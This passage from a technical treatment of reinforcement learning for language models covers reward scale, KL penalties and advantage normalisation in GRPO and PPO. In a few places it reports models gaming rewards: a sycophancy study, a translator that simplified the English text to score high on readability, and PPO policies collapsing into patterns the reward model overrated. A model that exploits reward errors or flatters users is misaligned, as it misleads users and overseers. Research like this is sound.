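If the scale drifts, Adam takes time to adjust. With its usual settings, $m$ averages over about ten steps and $v$ over about a thousand. If the gradient for one weight is steady and then becomes ten times as large, Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal size within 20 updates and are still three times normal after 100. If the gradient instead falls to a tenth, the steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size and are still at only 16% after 1,000 updates. Many reinforcement learning runs on language models last a few hundred steps, so they could end before the step size recovers.

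Adam also can't correct differences between prompts in the same batch, because it rescales only the total gradient. If the scores for one prompt are ten times as spread out as those for another, that prompt has about ten times the influence on the update. For the same reason, *ReCal* (2026), a method for training a model that routes questions to other language models, normalises advantages separately within each dataset.

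A constant step size can be a drawback for a critic, because if its targets become a thousand times larger, it needs far more steps to reach them. Larger rewards may also cause a limit on gradient size to apply at every step when it rarely applied before.

### The balance with the KL penalty

With rewards multiplied by $c$, RLHF maximises

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

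Adam can cancel the $c$ outside the brackets but not the one inside. Doubling every reward is therefore equivalent to halving $\beta$.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much this matters. To derive it for a single prompt, put the whole objective inside one logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

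Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, and define $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which is a proper probability distribution. The right-hand side then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For any two responses, $Z$ cancels:

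$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better response by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by $e^4 \approx 54.6$. Suppose the reference model gives the better response a 10% chance and the only alternative 90%. The optimal policy gives the better response a 45% chance if the gap is 1 and an 86% chance if it is 2. A value of $\beta$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the spread of the rewards, and a value that works with one reward model may be far too low or too high with another.

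Changing the reward scale can reverse which kind of response training makes more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical study of why training makes models tell users what they want to hear, constructs such a case. For example, suppose half of the reference model's responses agree with a user's mistake and always score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 3. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy agrees with the mistake 70% of the time. After every reward is tripled, it agrees only 20% of the time, because the rare responses that originally scored 3 now receive most of the probability. If the two groups' scores were swapped, tripling the rewards would make agreement more common.

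Multiplying the reward by a positive constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, but training runs that reach similar proxy rewards can differ in true reward. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training with a reset between rounds, each run to its optimum, lead to the same policy as one run with $\beta/k$. The proxy rewards in its experiments followed this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower $\beta$.

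In an older experiment, RLHF ended with lower reward when the penalty was weak. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposed a supervised alternative to RLHF, varied the penalty coefficient $\beta$ in RLHF with the other settings fixed. The final reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.77 at $\beta = 0.1$, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the low rewards at small $\beta$ to unstable training. If the optimiser cancels the overall scale of the objective, doubling the rewards at $\beta = 0.2$ would have the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to 0.1.

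### Why a learned reward has no natural scale

The designer of an answer checker chooses its scale, for example 0 and 1, but a reward model's scale depends on how it was trained. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer one response to another, the gap that fits their choices is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) therefore rewrites the optimum of RLHF with these log-odds in place of the reward.

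Label noise therefore changes the spread. The table shows the gaps before and after randomly flipping 10% of the labels, and the factor by which each gap multiplies the odds at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Annotators who agree | Gap | Gap with flipped labels | Odds factor | Odds factor with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 81 | 21 |
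| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 9,801 | 68 |

Flipped labels shrink large gaps between scores by a greater proportion than small ones. Multiplying the noisy scores by a constant can't restore the original gaps, so label noise distorts the reward as well as rescaling it.

These figures assume many labels for each pair. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, and a large network can fit nearly all of these labels. The reward gaps then keep widening as long as training continues. For a single pair with no other constraint, plain gradient descent makes the gap grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

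Regularisation, which penalises large weights or scores, stops this growth, and stronger regularisation stops it at a smaller gap. For example, adding $\lambda g^2/2$ to the loss for a gap $g$ stops the gap at 1.6 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and at 3.4 when $\lambda = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.5$, these gaps multiply the odds by about 26 and 830. Two reward models can therefore rank every response identically and still lead to very different policies.

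Score gaps may not be comparable even within one reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, warns that a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference in quality for some responses and mean nothing for others. It describes GOPO, an algorithm that replaces the scores in a group with their ranks. Ranks don't depend on reward scale, which is also why scale doesn't affect rejection sampling. But ranks discard the size of every gap, so a near tie between neighbouring responses counts as much as a clear win.

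### Adding several rewards

Developers often add rewards for different qualities, such as correctness, format and length. Rescaling one of them changes the objective even without a KL penalty. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward in a sum. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

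$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the reward that varies less.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model simplified the English sentence instead of translating it, and the output scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the trained model to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons. Normalising each reward separately before adding them raised this to 68.8%.

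In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward within its group, then add the results and normalise the sum over the whole batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
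| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% may result from scale, because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When the responses in a group differ only in format, GRPO enlarges that small difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, groups that differ in correctness can outweigh those that differ only in format.

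Separate normalisation has its own cost. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on training agents for mobile phones, objects that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes its effective weight and can change the ranking of responses. An invented group of four responses shows how this can happen:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity bonus | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate normalisation |
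|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.89 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.10 | −1.58 |

Separate normalisation gives the highest advantage to Response B, which is wrong but slightly shorter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training, reports four failed attempts to use GDPO and its variants, and attributes them to dilution of the correctness signal. This is weak evidence, because at least one of the runs also had technical faults.

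Lowering the weight of a secondary reward seems an obvious remedy, but under GRPO the weight can cancel. If every response in a group is equally correct, only the secondary reward $s$ varies, and with weight $w$ the advantage is

$$\frac{w\,(s - \bar s)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s - \bar s}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this effect in language-model agents that received an additional reward for making predictions. Training collapsed at all three weights tested, which covered a tenfold range.

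GDPO applies its weights after the group normalisation, so they don't cancel in this way. But when Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with GRPO and with GDPO, lowering the weight of a length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the length limit in either case. They think this is because the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

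Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%. The model had scored 55.4% before training. The share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but remained far below the 85.6% before training. *What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness.

### Evidence from games and control tasks

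Most controlled experiments on reward scale train agents in games or simulated robots, with algorithms that rely heavily on a critic. DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, handled reward scales that varied between games by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. With clipping, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man earned no more than eating a pellet, although a ghost can be worth 1,600 points in the game.

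To avoid this distortion, van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the critic's targets and trains the critic on normalised targets. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the critic's last layer so its predictions in the original units stay the same.

Across 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipped rewards and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games, and in one game its agent learned to hunt ghosts, but its scores fell substantially on some others. Clipping had changed the objective, which sometimes helped.

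In robotics, several papers recommended multiplying rewards by 0.1 when using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG trains a critic to predict the future reward of each action, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher predictions. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit from this scaling. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, unscaled rewards gave much higher returns.

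Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that scaling rewards had large effects, but that these were inconsistent across tasks and scales. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with reward scales below 0.01. The effect also changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

Even the finding that unscaled rewards work better on HalfCheetah depended on the implementation of DDPG. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) repeated three of Islam and colleagues' experiments with a different implementation, and the three reward scales performed equally well. The result for network size also changed, and only the result for batch size held.

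In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested a much wider range of scales in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. The table compares A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that uses a critic, with and without Pop-Art, over 12 runs each. Random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
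| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art normalises the critic's targets, so its success at a scale of 1,000 suggests that the critic caused the failure there. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so they can't fail in this way.

The failure at a scale of 0.001 probably has a different cause. A2C also had a bonus for randomness with a weight of 0.01, which works like a KL penalty towards random play. The difference between catching and missing the ball is 2 points, or 0.002 after scaling. This gap multiplies the odds of success by only $e^{0.002/0.01} \approx 1.22$ under the formula for the optimal policy, so even a perfectly trained policy would play almost at random. Luo didn't test this explanation.

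Luo mainly studied Disco103, an update rule found by automated search that carries an internal memory from one update to the next. With this memory, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 on Catch at every reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, it reached 0.8 only at scales of 1 and above. The effect of scale also varied by game. With rewards divided by ten, both A2C and Disco103 kept their full performance on a simplified Breakout, but on a simplified Freeway, A2C kept less than 1% of its performance and Disco103 about 15%.

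## Normalising and clipping rewards and advantages

Because a learned reward has no natural scale, RLHF code usually rescales it before updating the policy. Methods differ mainly in whether they compute the scale from all responses sampled so far, the current batch, or the responses to a single prompt. A scale shared across prompts preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards but does little to reduce noise. A separate scale for each prompt makes advantages about the same size for every prompt, even when the reward differences between a prompt's responses are only noise.

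### Running reward scaling

The mildest method divides each reward by a running standard deviation, computed from the rewards seen so far:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}$$

Because $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ changes slowly, normalisation scales every reward in a batch by nearly the same factor, so their order and relative gaps stay the same. This keeps the critic's targets at a consistent size and makes it easier to reuse a value of β with another reward model. Like any change of scale, it doesn't make the gradient more reliable, and an extreme score stays extreme relative to the others.

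### Normalising and clipping rewards

A stronger method subtracts the mean $m$ of recent rewards, divides by their standard deviation $s$ and limits the result:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r - m}{s},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Normalising a reward-model score is useful when training adds it to rewards with a fixed range. *FLOORA* (2026), a report on a language model for architectural design, combined a reward-model score with program-checked rewards between 0 and 1. Without normalisation, the reward-model score reached 28.7, but geometric correctness ended at 0.38 and varied widely across three runs. With moderate normalisation, the checked rewards were consistently high.

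Clipping stops one extreme score from dominating an update, but it also erases every difference beyond the threshold. With $\delta = 0.3$ and normally distributed rewards, 76% of responses fall outside the limits and receive exactly 0.3 or −0.3. The policy is then trained on little more than whether each response scored above the overall average.

Differences between prompts make this worse. Suppose recent rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and two responses to one prompt score 8 and 9. Their normalised rewards are 2 and 2.25, but clipping at 0.3 reduces both to 0.3, so the policy can't learn from them which response is better.

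### The PPO experiments of 2023

Zheng and colleagues (2023), discussed in the first section, tested these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model. With plain PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better. The policy had collapsed into a few patterns that the reward model scored highly. Its responses became longer and more predictable, and the distribution of rewards developed a long tail.

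| Change to plain PPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Running reward scaling | Followed the same course as plain PPO |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | More stable for a time |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar effect, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 | Stable over longer training |
| Changing advantages and clipping the critic's loss together | The changes conflicted |

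Looser clipping let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, but the higher rewards didn't imply better responses. Even with $\delta = 0.3$, response length and the other warning signs kept rising, which suggested that collapse would come later.

Clipping limits how much one response can move the weights, but it doesn't correct a repeated error in the reward. If a certain phrase earns the maximum reward every time, the policy can still learn to use it, only more slowly. The KL penalty, by contrast, grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

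The final method, PPO-max, normalised and clipped rewards using their historical mean and variance, and added a KL penalty, critic pre-training, gradient clipping and several other changes. It stayed stable for 10,000 steps, but with so many changes at once, that stability can't be attributed to normalisation alone. Zheng and colleagues also advise against combining several changes to the scores, although PPO-max clips both the rewards and the critic's loss. Their evidence therefore shows only that some combinations fail.

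### Whitening and shorter responses

Whitening means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, and tested a version of reward whitening that adds the mean back afterwards:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r-m}{s} + m = \frac{r}{s} - m\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

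Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. At equal lengths, their summaries did about as well as those from policies trained without it. The lower preference rate may therefore reflect length more than quality, either because GPT-3.5 favoured length itself or because longer summaries covered more of the post.

The second form of the equation may explain why the summaries became shorter. PPO assigns every token a reward, which consists of a KL penalty plus, at the last token, the reward model's score. Whitening subtracts the same amount, $m(1/s - 1)$, from every token's reward, so when $m$ is positive and $s$ is below 1, each extra token adds a penalty.

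For example, suppose every summary has 50 tokens and a score of 4, and the KL penalties are negligible. The mean reward per token is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.56. Whitening raises the final score from 4 to 7.14 but subtracts 0.063 at every token. Ending ten tokens earlier is then worth as much as an extra 0.35 points from the reward model. If the average reward were negative, this per-token penalty would become a bonus. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

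### One scale for the whole batch

PPO code also commonly whitens the advantages in each minibatch. With several responses per prompt, the equivalent method subtracts each group's mean and divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r_{\text{group}}}{s_{\text{batch}}}$$

This adjusts immediately when the typical reward gap changes, whereas Adam can take hundreds of updates. It also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps for different prompts.

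Because the scale is shared, one prompt can also affect all the others. Suppose the advantages for nine prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and those for a tenth have a standard deviation of 10. The batch standard deviation is then 3.3, so dividing by it shrinks the advantages for the nine ordinary prompts to less than a third of their size. The scale also depends on which prompts are in the batch, and if none of them has a real difference between its responses, the division enlarges the noise.

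### One scale for each prompt

GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of each group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r_{\text{group}}}{s_{\text{group}}}$$

The table shows a batch with two groups of four responses. The first group has one clear winner, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The second group is nearly tied, with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50.

| Response | Reward | Mean subtracted | Divided by batch deviation | Divided by group deviation |
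|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, winner | 1 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Group 1, each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| Group 2, highest | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| Group 2, lowest | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −1.41 |
| Group 2, each of the others | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Group normalisation multiplies the gaps in the first group by 2.3 and the gaps in the second by 141. The 0.02 difference between the best and worst responses in the second group therefore has slightly more influence than the difference of 1 in the first. If the reward model's scores are only accurate to within 0.1, the second group's advantages may be entirely noise.

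Training code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant as large as 0.1 would shrink the nonzero advantages in the second group to 0.09 and −0.09 but leave the winner's advantage in the first group at 1.41. A constant of one millionth has almost no effect on either group. Groups whose rewards are all equal produce no update, whatever the constant.

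In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), removing the division made the reward rise faster and peak higher. The rewards were graded assessments of open-ended answers, so the size of the gap between two rewards carries information about quality. This was a side experiment that used a different reward evaluator from the main runs, and a higher reward doesn't guarantee better answers.

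### The weight given to easy and hard prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a second problem, which arises even when the reward is right. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation changes how much that prompt counts in the objective. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is largest when half the responses are correct, so the division gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts than to medium ones.

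To calculate the effect, let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on a prompt and $\hat p$ the share of correct responses in one group. The score function $\psi$ averages $\nabla p/p$ over correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. GRPO gives correct responses an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and wrong ones $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$. For a given $\hat p$, the average update is then

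$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

In a very large group, $\hat p$ equals $p$, and the factor in front of $\nabla p$ becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate.

GRPO's objective can improve while the average success rate falls. Suppose a change to the weights raises the success rate on one prompt from 90% to 100% and lowers it on another from 60% to 45%. The average falls by 2.5 percentage points, but GRPO's objective gains 0.64 on the first prompt and loses only 0.30 on the second. Both the objective and the average success rate are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the difference between them matters most when the policy can't solve them all or training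 stops early.

Small groups limit the effect. The next table shows the weight GRPO gives to an improvement in a prompt's success rate, averaged over all groups, including those that produce no update.

| True success rate | 8 responses | 64 responses | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 1% or 99% | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

With eight responses, even a prompt with a 1% success rate gets only 1.4 times the weight of one with a medium success rate. With the 64 responses used for DeepSeekMath, it gets 3.4 times as much. Without the division, the weight is the same for every success rate.

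Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives nearly solved prompts more weight, but they still contribute less to the update than evenly split ones, measured by the sum of absolute advantages. *What Broke & Why* describes the updates from a group split 7–1 as the loudest. With seven correct responses and one wrong, the wrong response does have an advantage of −2.65, compared with 1 or −1 for each response in an even split. But each correct response has an advantage of only 0.38, so the absolute advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for the even split. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division raises the lopsided group's total from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

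Dr. GRPO fixes this by removing the division by the standard deviation, which leaves RLOO's advantage times a constant. It also removes GRPO's division by response length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so long wrong answers get a weaker correction per token. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this partly explains why responses kept getting longer while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. It also reports the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO.

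Dividing by the standard deviation also does not remove an error in the advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, in groups with both correct and wrong responses, GRPO overestimates the advantage of a correct response to a very easy prompt. For example, if the true success rate is 99%, a correct response is only 0.01 better than average. But a mixed group of eight has at most seven correct responses, so the estimated advantage of a correct response is at least 0.125 before the division. Without the division, groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, which produce no update, balance out this overestimate on average, apart from a constant factor.

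### When small differences are noise

With a learned reward, a small standard deviation may mean that the responses are equally good and the scores differ only by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse this case by writing each reward as

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the two are independent, the variance of the rewards is $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. Dividing by its square root gives every prompt's advantages a variance of 1, of which the noise accounts for

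$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Noise then accounts for 4% of the reward variance for the first prompt and 99% for the second. If we only subtract the group means, the second prompt has small advantages, and noise makes up 7% of the total variance across both prompts. If we also divide by the group standard deviations, both prompts count equally and the noise share rises to 51%.

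*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reasoning collapse in language-model agents, expresses the same problem as a lower limit on the error of the gradient estimate. With $K$ responses, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and reward variance $\mathrm{RV}$, the mean squared error of a prompt's normalised gradient is at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{RV}}\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$$

Apart from the averaging over $K$ responses, this is the noise term from the variance formula divided by the reward variance. For a single prompt, the division enlarges the useful gradient and the error by the same factor. It does harm when gradients from different prompts are added together, because it gives the most extra weight to the prompts with the least reliable gradients.

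Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward. They used three rewards: quality alone, quality multiplied by a measure of new phrases, and quality multiplied by a measure of how many other responses differed in meaning. Each cell shows the result with the division, then without it.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct responses |
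|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meanings | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved 14 of the 15 results, counting two further measures. The only decline, 0.9 points on creative writing, was well within the margin of error. Training on quality alone reduced the number of distinct responses from the original model's 5.28 to about 2 with or without the division, so the division wasn't the main reason for the loss of diversity.

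This is fairly good evidence that removing the division helps when the reward is learned, but weaker evidence about why. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model per setting and didn't measure the noise in the reward model. Removing the division also changes the strength of the KL penalty in their loss relative to the reward. The noise explanation does fit their second result, that the division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems, where the checker makes few random errors.

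*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes a similar argument for image generators. It proposes adjusting the division to reduce overestimated advantages and so lower the risk that the model exploits errors in the reward.

### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. Gradient ascent can safely take larger steps where the curvature is low, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the weights move. For a simplified policy and rewards of 0 and 1, they prove that the curvature near the current weights is at most a constant times the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. Dividing by that standard deviation therefore gives larger steps on prompts where the success rate has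 low curvature.

They then compare upper bounds on the size of the gradient that remains after a given number of steps. GRPO's bound is the bound without the division multiplied by

$$C = \frac{5}{2} \times \text{average standard deviation of the rewards}$$

where the average covers all prompts and training steps. The bound is therefore tighter with the division if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. A single prompt meets this condition when its success rate is below about 20% or above about 80%. In their training runs, $C$ ended between 0.28 and 0.47.

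The proof assumes that each prompt has one correct response, that gradients for different prompts are perpendicular, and that training uses exact gradients, which excludes the noise that concerns Li, Zhang and colleagues. With an exact right-or-wrong reward, a small standard deviation means that the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With a learned reward, it may mean only that the reward model can't distinguish between the responses. The two arguments are compatible because they describe different reasons for a small standard deviation.

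Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with eight responses per prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Division | GSM8K easy, 1.5B | GSM8K hard, 1.5B | MATH level 2, 1.5B | MATH levels 1–5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Whole batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
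| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all methods performed similarly for the first 100 steps. Dividing per prompt then moved ahead. On the hard problems, it led no division by about 7 points after 300 steps, but the lead shrank to 2.9 points by the end. If anything, the comparison favoured training without the division, because each method used its own best learning rate.

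The differences at 7 billion parameters are within the variation between runs. But model size may not explain this, because the model could already solve 68% of these training problems at the start. When Ge and colleagues trained it on a harder set, dividing per prompt scored about 2 points higher than dividing per batch and 6 points higher than not dividing on AMC, another mathematics competition. This was a single run on a small test, so the lead is only suggestive.

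With eight responses, group normalisation also can't change the balance between prompts much. Among groups with at least one correct and one wrong response, the factor $1/s_{\text{group}}$ ranges only from 2.0 to 3.0. Adam cancels most of the change in overall scale, leaving at most a 1.5-fold difference between prompts. The theoretical advantage has no such limit, because it assumes each standard deviation is known exactly.

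Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the adaptive steps without favouring easy and hard prompts. It samples each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides the update by the same quantity. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the direction of the true gradient. IS-GRPO also spends less computation on prompts the policy always solves or always fails. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment in the table, it reached 87.1%, a small lead over the other methods.

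### Which normalisation to use

In the largest comparison, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on verifiable mathematics with group division, batch division and no division, using 16 responses per prompt. All three performed similarly. They report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that they chose batch division because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis, then tested the choice again in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the design choices they tested this way affected how quickly the model improved more than the level it eventually reached.

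This fits the results of Ge and colleagues, whose gains were clearest partway through training and then narrowed. For reliable right-or-wrong rewards, all three methods are reasonable. Group division may speed up training when the prompts vary widely in difficulty and the policy hasn't yet solved most of them. With large groups, it gives even more weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which is a reason to use batch division or no division.

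For a single learned reward with graded scores, it is safer to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, because this preserves the difference between a clear win and a near tie. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation should do the same while keeping the overall scale steady, but Khatri and colleagues tested it only on verifiable rewards, so the argument for using it with a learned reward is mainly arithmetic. Neither method corrects a reward model that prefers the wrong responses.

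When training combines several rewards, they need comparable scales, so removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation isn't enough. In a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model trained without this division produced no correctly formatted responses, although its correctness reward rose higher than under standard GRPO.

In PPO, scaling rewards with running statistics is a reasonable way to keep the critic's targets at a steady size. Clipping rewards helps with rare extreme scores if the threshold is loose enough to preserve ordinary differences. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that if training is stable only with very tight clipping, the clipping may be delaying a collapse, and that a stronger KL penalty or a better reward model is needed.

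## When a reward model barely separates the responses

Training can also stall when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. The expected gradient is then close to zero, even if the reward model ranks all responses correctly and much better ones exist. Reward variance measures how widely the rewards are spread across the policy's own responses to one prompt. Unlike low gradient variance, which helps training, low reward variance slows it down.

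### Why a small spread means a small gradient

For a single prompt, the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score function $\psi$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if $V$ is the expected reward,

$$\|\nabla V\| \le \mathrm{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2}$$

A language model uses the softmax function to turn its logits into token probabilities, which keeps the second factor bounded. With respect to the logits, the mean squared score function is at most 1 per token, and the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated. Let $L$ be the response length and $\gamma$ the most that a small change in the weights can change the logits, per unit of change. Then

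$$\|\nabla V\| \le \gamma\sqrt{L}\;\mathrm{std}(r)$$

For example, suppose 99.9% of a policy's responses to a task earn a reward of −1 and 0.1% earn 1. If a single logit sets the chance of success $p$, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.002. At a success rate of 50%, the gradient would be 250 times as large, at 0.5, although the policy would have much less room to improve. Training the policy to imitate a correct answer avoids this problem, because the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, or 0.999.

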